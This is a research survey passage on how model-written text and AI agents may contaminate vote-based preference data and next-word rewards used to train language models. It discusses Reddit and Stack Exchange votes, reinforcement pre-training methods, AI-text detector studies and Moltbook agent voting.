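*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence on timing. It compares several models that predict which of two comments got more votes, across 45 Reddit communities. A standard reward model was right 80.9 percent of the time, and a similar model that also received information about timing was right 83.7 percent of the time. The gap was much larger on comments from January 2023, after training on data from 2022. There, the standard model was right 56.2 percent of the time and the model with timing information 68.0 percent.

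Timing therefore seems to help predict votes independently of the text. This could favor people who paste in a chatbot's answer, since they can post before anyone has had time to write one.

One way to reduce this problem is to use only pairs in which the later comment scored higher despite having had less time to collect votes. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which has 385,000 pairs from 18 Reddit communities, uses this rule. Neither Askell and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues describe a correction for timing.

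Votes also reflect a community's norms. Li and colleagues trained small models to recognize 19 attributes of a comment, such as humor or politeness, and then estimated how much each attribute mattered in each community. Length and detail mattered most in a forum for history questions, and sarcasm mattered most in a forum for stories about following rules out of spite. Supportiveness had more influence in a forum for people with abusive parents than in any other community.

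These patterns are plausible, but individual attributes explain little. In the history forum, the correlation between wordiness and votes was only 0.12. The language model Llama 3 405B wrote the examples that defined each attribute, so the analysis depends partly on what that model generated as sarcasm or support.

Differences between communities may help explain why Reddit was a weaker source than Stack Exchange in the WorldPM comparison. A reward model trained on Reddit as a whole has to average over communities that reward opposite things. Stack Exchange's sites cover different subjects but share a question-and-answer format and strict moderation.

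OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted only 57.9 percent of the Reddit votes correctly. A developer who replaces forum votes with the judgments of a general-purpose model would therefore get quite different labels.

### Close votes and one-sided votes

A label that says only which answer got more votes also discards the size of the difference. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, give the example of a Reddit thread about reducing the sugar in recipes. One pair of comments had 101 and 9 votes, and another had 15 and 14, yet both would get the same label. They replace the label with an estimated probability that the first comment is better:

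$$p = \frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c}$$

Here v₁ and v₂ are the vote counts, and c controls how many votes it takes to move the estimate away from one half. The table uses c = 1 and shows the difference in reward scores that corresponds to each probability under the Bradley-Terry model.

| Votes | Estimated probability | Difference in reward scores |
|---|---|---|
| 101 and 9 | 91% | 2.32 |
| 14 and 9 | 60% | 0.41 |
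| 15 and 14 | 52% | 0.06 |

The formula treats the counts as votes in a direct contest between two comments. On a forum, many readers vote on one comment without reading the other, so the probabilities are only approximate.

Wang and colleagues found that the vote margin mattered less than one might expect. A model trained on pairs that differed by one or two votes scored 79.9 percent on RewardBench, while one trained on pairs that differed by at least 11 scored 85.2 percent. On RM-Bench, the model trained on close pairs did better, with 75.2 percent against 71.1. If close votes are noisy but right more often than wrong, many of them together still show which kinds of answers readers like. Averaging over many pairs does not remove a consistent advantage, such as being posted first.

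### What votes do not teach

People who answer a forum question almost always address it, so votes rarely compare a relevant answer with an irrelevant one. Rosset and colleagues trained a small model on votes from 905,000 Stack Exchange posts and had it rank the real answers to a question among about 40 answers to related questions. It scored 31.2 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 100. Adding training pairs with off-topic answers raised the score to 64.3. WorldPM's steady improvement on adversarial tests suggests that larger models trained on far more votes can learn some of the difference between relevant and irrelevant answers without these added pairs.

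Rosset and colleagues also found that a model trained only on votes gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people had rated highly. Its training answers all came from forum members, whose style is very different from ChatGPT's. To correct this and other problems, the researchers added pairs in which ChatGPT had written one or both answers. In some of these, ChatGPT combined the two most popular human answers, and the combination was labeled as better than the question's less popular answers.

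The added pairs made the reward model more useful for scoring chatbots, but they also trained it to score certain model-written answers above human ones. The researchers checked this assumed ranking with human raters and removed any type of pair in which people chose the supposedly better answer less than 70 percent of the time.

### Cleaning the votes with another model

Wang and colleagues at first assumed that the votes contained many errors. They scored the answers with an existing reward model from the Qwen team and removed every pair in which that model disagreed with the voters. Accuracy on RewardBench then rose from 69.0 to 85.4 percent with Quora data, but only from 84.4 to 84.9 percent with Stack Exchange data.

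They then trained models on the pairs they had removed. These models chose the right answer on RewardBench 16 to 20 percent of the time, so they had learned nearly the reverse of the benchmark's labels. If the removed labels had been random errors, accuracy would have been near 50 percent.

This result follows largely from how the filter works. The filter removes every label that contradicts the older reward model's judgment. The votes still affect which pairs remain, but each remaining label is the one the older model would have chosen. A new reward model trained on these pairs therefore learns mostly the older model's preferences, even if people wrote all the answers and cast all the votes. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend keeping the labels that contradict the older model.

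### The age of the votes and the decline of Stack Exchange

Older language models' possible influence on WorldPM's data depends on when people wrote the answers and cast the votes, but Wang and colleagues do not give these dates. Their appendix describes answer lengths, vote counts and the number of replies per question. It does not name a data archive or a collection period, so the 15 million pairs could include answers written after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

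They probably make up a small part of the data, because activity on the network's largest site, the programming forum Stack Overflow, has collapsed. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*, users asked 17,938 questions in December 2024, 3,314 in December 2025 and 1,442 in July 2026, which is 99.3 percent below the March 2014 peak. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862 for December 2025.

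The number of questions peaked long before generative AI, according to monthly counts from Stack Exchange's interface in Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask*. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, a slow, steady decline began around June 2020, and ChatGPT sped it up. The article also attributes the decline to strict moderation, which made it hard for newcomers to ask a question that would stay open.

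The kinds of questions changed as well. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes research that found posts on existing topics fell 13.4 percent in the months after ChatGPT's release, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose 3.9 percent. People apparently took their routine questions to chatbots and brought more unusual ones to the forum. New votes therefore cover fewer of the ordinary requests that chatbots receive.

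They are also too few to replace the old ones. PPC Land counts 12,322 questions on Stack Overflow in the first seven months of 2026, a rate of about 21,000 a year. If every question supplied one usable pair, a year of new questions would add about 0.14 percent to a collection of 15 million pairs. Other Stack Exchange sites would add more, but many questions would supply no pair.

Reddit is much more active, but researchers have trouble accessing its data. Li and colleagues describe the January 2023 collection they used as the last publicly available licensed Reddit dataset.

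A developer who mines Stack Exchange today therefore gets mostly old votes. This limits the influence of chatbots, so frozen archives are a possible defense against it. But the highest-voted answer to a programming question may describe software that has since changed, while newer and more accurate answers have had few readers to vote for them.

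## Reinforcement pre-training: the next word of a web page as the reward

WorldPM learned from forum votes, which most web pages don't have. But almost every position in a text has a next word, and in 2025 several teams began using it as a reward. The model reasons about how a text might continue, and the training procedure scores the reasoning or the resulting guess against the real continuation. This needs no raters, so developers could in principle use any page in a crawl. The page's text replaces the rater's judgment, so if an older model wrote the page, training rewards the new model for predicting the older model's text.

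Ordinary pretraining only raises the probability of the next word, while these methods use reinforcement learning, as RLHF does.

### Rewarding a correct guess

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft Research, introduced the method in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (RPT). The model receives the beginning of a text, writes out its reasoning, then guesses what comes next. The guess earns a reward of 1 if it matches the text exactly and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and training favors the reasoning that led to correct guesses.

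The training text was OmniMATH, a collection of 4,428 competition-level math problems with solutions, taken from sites such as the Art of Problem Solving forum. Many tokens in such a text are easy to predict without reasoning, so the researchers used a small model to measure the uncertainty of each next-token prediction and dropped the positions where it was very low.

The researchers started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length before answering. The table shows how often each model predicted the next token correctly on 200 OmniMATH samples held out of training. The columns use increasingly strict thresholds for uncertainty.

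| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reasoning | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Starting model, with reasoning | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After RPT, with reasoning | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

Reasoning at first made the predictions far worse, but after training it made them 3 to 4 points better than direct prediction. This improvement took a lot of computation. The main run had 1,000 steps with 256 positions each, so the model wrote about two million chains of reasoning to learn from roughly a quarter of a million positions, while ordinary pretraining covers trillions.

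The benefit carried over to other tasks. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 68.9 to 71.1 percent. On a set of problems with checkable answers, the RPT model scored 56.3 percent, up from the starting model's 51.2. Ordinary next-token training on the same math text lowered the starting model's score to 10.7 percent, presumably because the written solutions lack the long reasoning it relied on. Dong and colleagues note that they tested mostly mathematical text and started from a model that could already reason, and name general internet text as a next step.

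### Rewarding a useful thought

A matching reward treats a near miss and a wild guess alike. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a paper mainly from NVIDIA, instead reward a thought by how much it raises the probability of the real next token:

$$r = \ln p(\text{next token} \mid \text{context, thought}) - \ln \bar p(\text{next token} \mid \text{context})$$

The second term comes from a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions, which predicts the token without a thought. The reward is 0.69 if a thought raises the probability of the real token from 20 to 40 percent, and −0.69 if it lowers the probability to 10 percent. Every position gives a usable signal, so RLP needs no filter for difficult tokens, although the researchers used only one random token per document to save computation.

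The small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 30.3 percent on a set of math and science tests before further training. Ordinary training on the same text raised the average to 30.9 percent, while RLP raised it to 36.0 percent. After all three models received identical further training, they averaged 39.3, 39.9 and 42.5 percent respectively, so RLP kept a smaller lead. With equal computation, RLP averaged 42.9 percent and RPT 35.7 percent.

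A 12-billion-parameter model improved more, from 42.8 to 61.3 percent, but part of its advantage depends on how answers are scored. After further training, the RLP version scored 64.5 percent on science, against 58.9 percent for the comparison model, when each gave its single most probable answer. When the researchers averaged over four sampled answers, the RLP version scored lower, at 64.8 percent against 66.9 percent.

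Hatamizadeh and colleagues also tried RLP on question-and-answer pairs from Common Crawl. The small model's average rose from 34.2 to 42.1 percent, close to the 43.4 percent it reached with a curated reasoning collection. (These averages weight the tests differently from the ones above.) Crawl text is therefore a practical source of this reward, at least for math and science.

### Adding a second model as judge

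*BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates reasoning from prediction. One model describes what kind of word should come next without seeing the real word. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads only this description and assigns probabilities to possible next words. The reward is the probability the second model assigns to the real next word.

The training text consisted of 178 short murder mysteries, from which GPT-4.1 mini selected about 45,000 words that seemed to require reasoning. The average score on ten reasoning tests rose from 69.7 to 70.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 67.1 to 67.4 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These gains are small, but a version that rewarded exact matches lowered the averages to 66.4 and 61.5 percent.

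BOW also subtracts a penalty when the judge's predictions from the description differ from those it would make from the original text. Shen and colleagues added this to keep the descriptions from shrinking to one or two specific words. In a human evaluation of 150 sentences, annotators picked BOW's reasoning as the most thorough in 83 percent of cases with the penalty, up from 52 percent without it. But they picked its prediction as the best in 41 percent of cases, down from 81 percent, because the descriptions had become too general.

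The penalty also ties the reward to an existing chatbot's predictions of what comes next, so that older model influences the training even if people wrote all of the text.

### Preferring the dataset's answer to the model's own

A developer can also get preference pairs directly from a text by assuming that the text is better than whatever the model would have written. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called SPIN that relies on this assumption. The current model answers prompts from a dataset, and a new model is trained to favor the dataset's answers over the current model's. The process then repeats with the new model's answers.

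In one example, the prompt asked how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The model answered with precise percentages that it had probably made up. The dataset's answer noted a lack of current data and suggested buses, and the method labeled it as better. After one round, the model also avoided percentages.

Over several rounds with 50,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 percent, with each round helping less than the one before. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the process stops only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's, so the dataset limits how good the answers can get.

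The SPIN paper describes that ceiling as human, but its prompts and answers came from UltraChat, whose conversations the paper says were produced with OpenAI's Turbo APIs. The admission of having no current data is what one would expect from a chatbot. SPIN therefore trained one model to prefer another model's answers to its own, and the method worked well by the paper's own measures.

### From words to sentences and judged continuations

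Later work rewards longer continuations. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, describes training a model to predict the next sentence, or a missing one in the middle. A second model decides whether the prediction means the same as the original, so different wording can still earn the reward. A 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose from 31.3 to 39.4 percent.

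The text came from sources such as Wikipedia, arXiv and threaded conversations. The researchers describe removing near-copies, personal information, test questions and low-quality pages, and using a language model to make some of the quality decisions. They do not mention checking whether people wrote the text.

Two papers adapt the idea to unusual model designs. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) picks positions where the model is uncertain and rewards continuations whose internal representations resemble those of the real text. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies RPT to models that repeat an internal computation instead of writing out their reasoning.

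In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, a paper from Meta, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) go further by letting other text replace the original as the preferred continuation. For each 128-token passage, a finished chatbot compares the original continuation with a rewritten version and the new model's attempts, and training favors the highest-scoring candidate. When used to continue training a 1.4-billion-parameter model, this method won up to 86.3 percent of quality comparisons against ordinary pretraining.

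This makes the reward depend more on the judge and less on who wrote the page. The page still matters for factual accuracy, because the instructions for judging accuracy describe the original continuation as human and require the judge to assume it is accurate. The judge would therefore treat an error on a chatbot-written page as true.

### How a minority of AI text can change the best guess

The effect of AI text on a matching reward can be large even when most of the corpus is human. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that after a certain opening, people continue with word y 50 percent of the time and word z 40 percent of the time. An earlier model continues with y 20 percent of the time and z 80 percent. If a share c of the corpus comes from that model, the frequencies are:

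$$P(y) = 0.5 - 0.3c, \qquad P(z) = 0.4 + 0.4c$$

The two are equal when c is one seventh, or about 14 percent. Above that share, z is the better guess, although people prefer y.

| | People wrote everything | The earlier model wrote a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of y and z in the corpus | 50% and 40% | 42.5% and 50% |
| Best prediction under RLP's reward | 50% and 40% | 42.5% and 50% |
| Best guess under RPT's reward | Always y | Always z |

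A logarithmic reward such as RLP's is highest on average when the model predicts each word with its actual frequency, so the effect of AI text grows gradually. An exact-match reward is highest on average when the model always guesses the most common word, so a small change in the corpus can switch the guess entirely from one word to another. BOW's reward without the penalty also favors always predicting the most common word, because it uses the probability itself, not its logarithm. With the human frequencies, a judge that always predicted y would get an average reward of 0.5, while one that predicted the true frequencies would get 0.42.

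The threshold depends on how strongly people favor y and how strongly the model favors z. Here people favor y by 10 points and the model favors z by 60, so the threshold is 10 / (10 + 60), or about 14 percent. If people favored y by 40 points, the threshold would be 40 percent. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24 percent of pages contain AI text, which falls between these two thresholds. Real AI text also comes from many models, which may not favor the same word.

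Context can weaken the effect. If a page's opening reads like a chatbot's work, the new model can learn to guess z there and y on pages that read like human writing, so the reversal is a problem mainly where the opening gives little sign of who wrote it. A real training run would also stop well before the model always made the same guess.

### How AI text weakens the penalty on model habits

AI text affects methods like SPIN differently, because they compare the corpus with a model's own output. This second illustration assumes that the AI text in the corpus comes from the model that supplies the losing answers, or from one that writes much like it.

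Let h be the probability that a person would write a certain text and m the probability that the model would. The winning answers come from the corpus, where the text has probability (1 − c)h + cm. The losing answers come from the model, where it has probability m. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that fits these labels perfectly scores the text by the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{(1-c)h + cm}{m} = \ln\left((1-c)\frac{h}{m} + c\right)$$

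| h/m | Score with no AI text | Score with 25% AI text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −1.36 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.05 |

With 25 percent AI text, the scores of texts that people favor barely change, falling by at most 0.29. But the penalty on texts that the model favors and people avoid weakens a great deal, because no score can fall below ln 0.25, or −1.39, however rarely people write such a text.

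For example, suppose a stock closing paragraph is ten times as common in the model's answers as in people's. The paragraph would win 9 percent of comparisons under the clean score, and about 25 percent under the contaminated one, against a text that the model and people write equally often. The comparisons are meant to remove such habits, and contamination makes them less effective.

This does not always make the model worse. The score measures how typical a text is of the corpus, not how good it is, so it also penalizes anything models do better than people. In SPIN's experiment, another model wrote all the answers, and benchmark scores still improved. The formula does not cover that case directly, because a stronger model's answers differ from those of the model being trained.

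### Where the next word is less exposed

In both calculations, AI text matters only if models and people would continue a text differently. When the problem determines the next token, as with the result of a multiplication, a correct solution contains the same number whoever wrote it. Developers can also check the final answer and discard wrong solutions. Mathematics with checkable answers and code that developers can run against tests are therefore less exposed than advice, fiction or conversation.

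Mathematical text still leaves room for stylistic choices. In one of RPT's examples, the model has to continue a lesson on vectors after the words "we can go over some", and its reasoning includes "examples", "steps" and "methods" as candidates. All three are correct, but the model is rewarded only for the word the author used, which is a matter of habit. A filter that selects uncertain positions keeps both difficult calculations and free choices of wording like this one. It may also skip more of the AI-written text, which tends to be more predictable. Rewarding a sentence for its meaning, as Li and colleagues do, reduces the influence of the author's wording but not of what the author chose to talk about.

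None of the experiments described here varied the share of AI text in the training corpus, so neither effect has been measured directly. A test could start with text from before 2022, replace known shares of it with a model's continuations, and train one model with each reward. Testing the models' predictions on unaltered human text would then show whether exact-match rewards reverse sooner than logarithmic ones.

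## Reddit: model-written comments and the votes they receive

The effect of model-written answers on a reward model trained on forum votes depends on how common those answers are and how often they get more votes than competing answers. Researchers have estimated both on Reddit, where people still post far more than on Stack Exchange.

In *Machines in the Crowd*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran an AI-text detector on three years of comments from 51 subreddits. Model-written comments were rare, came from a small group of users, and usually got about as many votes as human ones. When the votes clearly differed, the model-written ones nearly always got more.

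### Searching for model-written comments

La Cava and colleagues collected 38 million comments from January 2022 to December 2024. They kept only comments of at least 250 tokens because detectors work better on longer texts. That left 9.03 million, or about a quarter, and excluded nearly all quick replies and jokes.

The researchers' detector, Fast-DetectGPT, uses a small language model to compare the probability of a text with that of slightly altered versions. If the original is unusually probable, a machine probably wrote it. The researchers counted a comment as model-written only if the detector gave at least a 0.99 probability that it was. Lowering this threshold to 0.95 doubled the estimated share, so the results are more useful for comparing communities than for measuring the true share of model-written comments.

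The subreddits fall into five types. The table shows the highest monthly share for each type.

| Subreddit | Type | Peak share | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/teenagers | Identity | 8.46% | February 2023 |
| r/malefashionadvice | Social support | 7.69% | July 2023 |
| r/askscience | Information | 6.33% | July 2023 |
| r/funny | Chat | 3.13% | May 2023 |
| r/politics | Discussion | 1.28% | September 2023 |

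The highest peak, in r/teenagers, is also the most doubtful, because the detector flagged comments there even before ChatGPT's release. The researchers read some of these early comments and found repetitive text without punctuation, which they attribute to older text generators. But teenagers also write this way, and repetition makes text easier to predict, so the detector may have flagged human comments.

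On average, at most 2 percent of users in any month had posted a flagged comment. After the first wave of adoption, about 20 percent of these users' comments were flagged. La Cava and colleagues conclude that a small, persistent group relies on AI for much of its writing. This is plausible, but a user with five long comments would also have a share of 20 percent if the detector flagged one by mistake.

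The flagged comments were longer than the others, averaging 335 words against 264 in information communities and 419 against 253 in discussion communities. They also scored higher for status, meaning appreciation or admiration of another person, in all five types of community, and for emotional support in three. Human comments scored higher in all five for similarity, which includes references to shared experience.

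The reported tone resembles that of chatbot prose, but the paper's measurement of it is weak. A classifier first decides whether a comment expresses a given tone. If it does, the comment's score depends only on its length under the paper's formula. The graphs leave out comments that don't express the tone. If the reported differences use the same scores, they may reflect comment length more than strength of tone.

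### How the comments did in the voting

La Cava and colleagues measured a comment's success by its upvotes minus its downvotes. They compared flagged and unflagged comments from the same subreddit and month, using only the 102 subreddit-month pairs with at least 50 comments of each kind.

Unflagged comments far outnumbered flagged ones, so for each case the researchers drew 1,000 random bootstrap samples of unflagged comments, each as large as the flagged group. They compared each sample with the flagged comments using the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the comments by votes and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain. Because the test uses ranks, one viral comment cannot decide the result. The researchers counted a difference as real if more than half of the 1,000 tests were significant at the 5 percent level.

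They measured the size of each difference with Cliff's delta. Imagine pairing every flagged comment with every unflagged one:

$$\delta = P(\text{flagged comment has more votes}) - P(\text{unflagged comment has more votes})$$

A δ of 0 means neither group has an advantage, and a δ of 1 means the flagged comment always wins. If ties count as half a win, the flagged comment wins (1 + δ)/2 of the pairings.

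The researchers found a significant difference in 26 of the 102 cases, and the flagged comments did better in all but one of those 26. Their breakdown by subreddit covers 24 of them.

| Subreddit | Months with a difference | Average delta | Pairings won by the flagged comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/relationship_advice | 10 | 0.28 | 64% |
| r/teenagers | 7 | 0.20 | 60% |
| r/technology | 3 | 0.27 | 64% |
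| r/politics | 2 | 0.30 | 65% |
| r/explainlikeimfive | 1 | 0.17 | 59% |
| r/worldnews | 1 | −0.28 | 36% |

Chance alone would produce at most about five significant cases, and they would not fall so consistently on one side. But the r/teenagers cases begin in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, so some of them cannot reflect readers' opinions of ChatGPT's writing. The r/relationship_advice results, which start in December 2022, are better evidence of those opinions.

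Votes may also have differed in the other 76 cases. With 50 comments in each group, a difference is significant only if delta is above roughly 0.23 or below roughly -0.23, so the test would usually miss a modest advantage. The same threshold probably makes the deltas in the table too high, because the researchers averaged only the samples that gave significant results.

They also describe their matching as weak because it doesn't control for the topic or the author's popularity. It also doesn't control for length or posting time, either of which could explain the extra votes.

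The pattern was different for top-level posts, where flagged posts did worse in 8 of the 14 cases with a significant difference, including four quarters in r/CryptoCurrency with an average delta of −0.29. La Cava and colleagues suggest that readers are more critical of posts than of comments. Developers who mine Reddit mostly pair comments under the same post, so the results for comments matter more for preference data.

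### Advice communities compared with hobby communities

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares subreddits where a chatbot could answer most questions, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with hobby subreddits such as r/knitting. Its results rule out a drop of more than 3.4 percent in advice posts relative to hobby posts in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Reddit therefore kept producing new questions while Stack Overflow declined.

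Post counts could hold steady if AI-written posts were replacing human ones. To check, Ibrahim and Zaki scored posts and 223,775 comments from up to 149 subreddits, comparing 2021–22 with 2024–25. They did not label any text as human or AI. Instead, they measured how the average detector score changed in each group:

$$\text{extra AI share} = \frac{\text{change in advice communities} - \text{change in hobby communities}}{S}$$

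S is the difference in average score between human text and test text written by a known model. For posts, the average score fell by 0.102 in advice communities and by 0.155 in hobby communities, a difference of 0.053. GPT-4o's texts scored 2.48 higher than human posts, and dividing 0.053 by this S gives an extra AI share of about 2.1 percentage points. With the other three test models, the estimate is between 2.8 and 3.4 points.

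Comments showed no such rise. The detector Binoculars showed a change of −0.5 points in advice communities relative to hobby communities (95 percent interval −3.0 to 2.2). Fast-DetectGPT showed a decline of 5.7 points, which Binoculars did not confirm.

This method cancels out any detector bias that stays the same over time, such as a tendency to flag a certain kind of writer. However, it cannot measure the total amount of AI text. If models had written 10 percent of new comments in both groups, the estimate would be zero. The comparison also leaves out two subreddits from La Cava's study, r/askscience and r/explainlikeimfive, which Ibrahim and Zaki put in a separate group for casual curiosity. Comments in that group showed an extra rise of 1.6 to 2.5 points with Binoculars and 5.9 with Fast-DetectGPT, but the group contains only six subreddits.

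Ibrahim and Zaki also tested how well the detectors recognize chatbot replies to real Reddit posts. They report the probability that a detector rates a random chatbot reply as more machine-like than a random human comment, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.79 for replies from GPT-4o but 0.55 to 0.66 for the three other models. Binoculars did better, with 0.94 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4, but it was unreliable for DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2.

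La Cava and colleagues relied on Fast-DetectGPT, so they probably missed many model-written comments. Their longer comments would have been easier to classify than the ones in this test, which could be as short as 200 characters. But if the detector mainly catches easily recognized comments, the votes on those may not be typical of the votes on all model-written comments.

### Estimates for 2026

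The most recent figures come from Pangram, whose detection software several crawl studies used. Its browser extension scans posts as people scroll past them. PPC Land reports that between April and early July 2026, users who agreed to share their results supplied about a million items of at least 50 words from five platforms. Roughly 265,000 of these were Reddit replies, and the detector classified 98.1 percent of the replies as human-written. It classified 11.6 percent of top-level Reddit posts as AI-written.

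According to the technology news site The Decoder, 13 percent of Reddit posts and replies longer than 250 words, counted together, were fully AI-generated, compared with 3 percent of those with 50 to 250 words. A developer who prefers detailed answers may therefore collect more AI text than the average for replies suggests.

Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, considers the results a lower bound because people who install an AI detector are likely to block or mute accounts that post AI text, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. Pangram estimates that it wrongly flags one human text in 10,000, but nobody has checked this rate on Reddit comments. Reddit also deletes AI-generated posts and bans spam accounts, which removes some AI text before readers see it.

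The sample is useful for studying preference data because Reddit usually shows popular comments first, so the comments that people scroll past are more likely than average to be the winners in preference pairs. If model-written comments won far more often than human ones, they should be common in the sample, but they are not.

How often a detector wrongly flags human writing as AI-generated may also depend on who wrote it. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) tested an older detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9 percent of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5 percent of posts by general users. The researchers could not rule out that some posts were AI-generated, which could also explain the difference.

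### From comments to preference pairs

A modest share of model-written answers affects a larger share of preference pairs, because each pair has two chances to include one. Suppose models wrote a share m of the answers and a developer draws pairs at random. Both answers are human with probability (1 − m)², so the share of pairs with at least one model-written answer is:

$$1-(1-m)^2 = 2m(1-m) + m^2$$

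The term 2m(1 − m) is the share of mixed pairs, with one human-written and one model-written answer, and m² is the share of pairs in which models wrote both.

| Model-written share of answers | Mixed pairs | Both model-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9%, Pangram's figure for Reddit replies | 3.7% | 0.04% | 3.8% |
| 6.33%, the peak in r/askscience | 11.9% | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 10% | 18% | 1% | 19% |
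| 24% | 36% | 6% | 42% |

The last row uses the share of web pages with AI text that Visokay and colleagues estimate for August 2026. Nothing suggests that the share of forum answers with AI text is that high.

Mixed pairs matter most because they compare human writing with model writing directly. If model-written answers win half of these pairs, the votes don't train a reward model to favor either kind. If they win 64 percent, as in r/relationship_advice during its ten significant months, the Bradley-Terry formula implies a difference in reward scores of ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.58.

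A reward model that can recognize model-written text would learn this difference even if mixed pairs were rare, though more of them would provide more evidence. If only 1.9 percent of answers were model-written, a collection as large as WorldPM's 15 million pairs would still include about 560,000 mixed ones. But the scores for features that people also use, such as length or headings, depend on all the pairs, so a small number of model-written answers would change them only slightly.

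Real pairs are not random. If model-written answers cluster in certain threads, they affect fewer pairs than the formula predicts. In the extreme case where models write every answer in 10 percent of threads and none elsewhere, only 10 percent of pairs contain model-written answers, instead of the predicted 19 percent.

The choice of pairs can also increase the share that include model-written text. If one of ten answers in a thread is model-written, 9 of the 45 possible pairs include it. If that answer gets the most votes and the developer pairs the top answer with each of the others, all nine of the resulting pairs include it.

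### Moltbook, where AI agents vote

The calculations so far assume that people cast the votes. On Moltbook, a website modeled on Reddit that launched in January 2026, the posts, comments and votes come from AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to act on their own. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 active agents for *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*. They published the data, so a developer could download these votes as easily as human ones.

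Agents on Moltbook almost never downvote. Downvotes made up 0.31 percent of 13.5 million votes on posts, and only 1.3 percent of the posts with comments had received one. A low score therefore usually means that few agents upvoted the post, and is weak evidence that any agent considered it bad.

Upvotes also tend to rise with the author's karma, a running total of approval on the site. The rank correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.32 between upvotes and the size of the discussion. Agents may be voting for familiar names, but good authors would also collect both karma and upvotes.

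Upvotes also increase less with discussion size on Moltbook than on human Reddit. A discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations, including hidden disagreement and votes that stop arriving before comments do, and rejected all of them. A developer who uses votes to measure readers' interest would therefore need a different scale for each site.

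The votes may not be independent either. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. If any two of these agents' votes have a correlation of ρ, then n votes carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

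With 88 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, this gives about 9 votes. The correlation is invented for illustration. Most registered agents never posted or commented. Moltbook also cannot verify that agents act without human direction, so some votes may reflect a person's instructions.

Agents may also upvote different subjects than people do. In a sample of 357 posts about science and research, *How do AI agents talk about science and research* (2026) found that philosophical posts received 1.58 times as many upvotes as others. The paper had no human comparison group, so it is unclear whether this preference is specific to agents.

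Developers who know about Moltbook can leave it out of their data. Votes cast by agents on a forum meant for people would be harder to exclude, because a vote count doesn't show who voted.

### Reddit Answers and the comments it selects

Reddit's own AI search tool, Reddit Answers, retrieves threads from across the site, selects comments from them, and writes a summary with quotations. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked it each of 10,000 questions three times, basing the questions on posts from 20 advice communities. They compared the comments it selected with others in the same threads.

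A comment's score was the best predictor of selection. An increase of one standard deviation in its score rank within the thread multiplied the odds of selection by 2.88, which would raise a 10 percent chance to about 24 percent. The median selected comment outscored 91 percent of the comments in its thread and appeared 1.2 hours after the post, while the median unselected comment appeared after 5.9 hours.

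The same increase in formality multiplied the odds of selection by 1.49. This is partly because voters also favor formal comments, but formality still multiplied the odds by 1.21 after the researchers accounted for score, position and age. Comments about personal experience were less likely to be selected (odds ratio 0.79), as were comments with positive emotion (0.80) or social warmth (0.92).

These preferences don't clearly favor chatbot text. A formal, well-organized reply would benefit, but the appreciative tone that La Cava and colleagues report could count against it. Goyal and colleagues compared comments by position, language and author but didn't separate model-written comments from human-written ones, so the net effect is unknown.

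Reddit Answers could influence votes without casting any. If readers follow its links and upvote the comments it quotes, comments with an early lead would gain a further advantage, and a developer who later mines the thread would see only the higher scores. The audit did not track votes after selection, so it cannot show whether this happens.

"I", "me" and similar words also made up only 0.06 percent of the words in the summaries, compared with 3.3 percent in the comments they quote. A developer who used these summaries as examples of good advice would teach a model to leave out the personal experience that many people go to Reddit to read.

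## Preference labels made by models: the preference leakage experiments

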